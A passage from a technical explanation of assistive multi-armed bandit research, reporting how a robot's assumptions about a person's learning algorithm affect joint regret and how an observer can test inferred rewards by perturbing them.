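| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
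| Knows rewards | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

When the robot correctly assumed how the person learned, it helped every learner except the Gittins learner, who had little room to improve. A wrong assumption made the other four learners worse off in 10 of 20 cases. The ε-greedy learner benefited only from the robot trained for it, and did worst when the robot assumed that the person knew the rewards.

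Some wrong assumptions did no harm. UCL learners gained slightly more from a robot trained for Thompson sampling than from one trained for UCL, probably because training finds only an approximately optimal robot. The robot trained for an ε-greedy learner helped all four of the weaker learners. Chan and colleagues don't explain why, but they suggest looking for groups of learners that one robot can serve.

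Learners that chose less randomly were easier to help. Across 12 versions of the learners, the pair's regret tended to be lower when the first five suggestions contained more information (correlation −0.82). In another version of the game, where the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose, the trained robot first tried the arms on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally used what it had learned. When the robot assumed that the person knew the rewards, it skipped trying the arms on the person's behalf.

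All of these people were simulated, and Chan writes that even a simple application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, by Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), extends the model to people who avoid risk, but it lets the robot see the rewards, which removes the main difficulty.

### Checking an assumed algorithm

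An observer that isn't sure which algorithm the person uses can repeat the analysis with several candidates. If it has to act, it can choose the assumption with the smallest worst-case loss. In Chan and colleagues' table, that is the assumption that the person is an ε-greedy learner, which has a largest loss of 1.09, compared with 3.95 for the assumption that the person knows the rewards. This limits the loss only if the person's actual algorithm is among the candidates.

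An observer that only has to estimate the gap between the arms' mean rewards can report a range. Suppose only the pull counts remain from a million-round record, and they show 110 pulls of arm 2. The gap is about 0.5 if the demonstrator ran UCB and about 1.0 if it ran elimination. Some conclusions hold across the whole range. For example, arm 1 would still be better if each of its rewards fell by 0.3.

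If the observer also knows the order of the choices, they can fit each algorithm to the early part of the record and predict the rest. In the running example, UCB pulls arm 2 about 90 times in the first 10,000 rounds. For the remaining 990,000 rounds, an observer who assumes UCB expects about 20 more pulls, one who assumes elimination expects none, and one who assumes a Boltzmann learner that already knows the rewards expects about 8,900. These predictions differ enough that the observer can clearly tell from the later choices which assumption is closest.

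Accurate predictions still don't prove that the inferred rewards are right. Reversed UCB would also predict the actions accurately, and so would UCB with twice the confidence width and rewards on twice the scale. To check the rewards, the observer has to change them by a known amount and start a new run. Suppose it lowers every reward from arm 1 by 0.75. A UCB demonstrator will then settle on arm 2 if the original gap was 0.5, and on arm 1 if it was 1.0. A laboratory could run this test on its own program, and a film service could approximate it by charging extra for a viewer's favourite genre.
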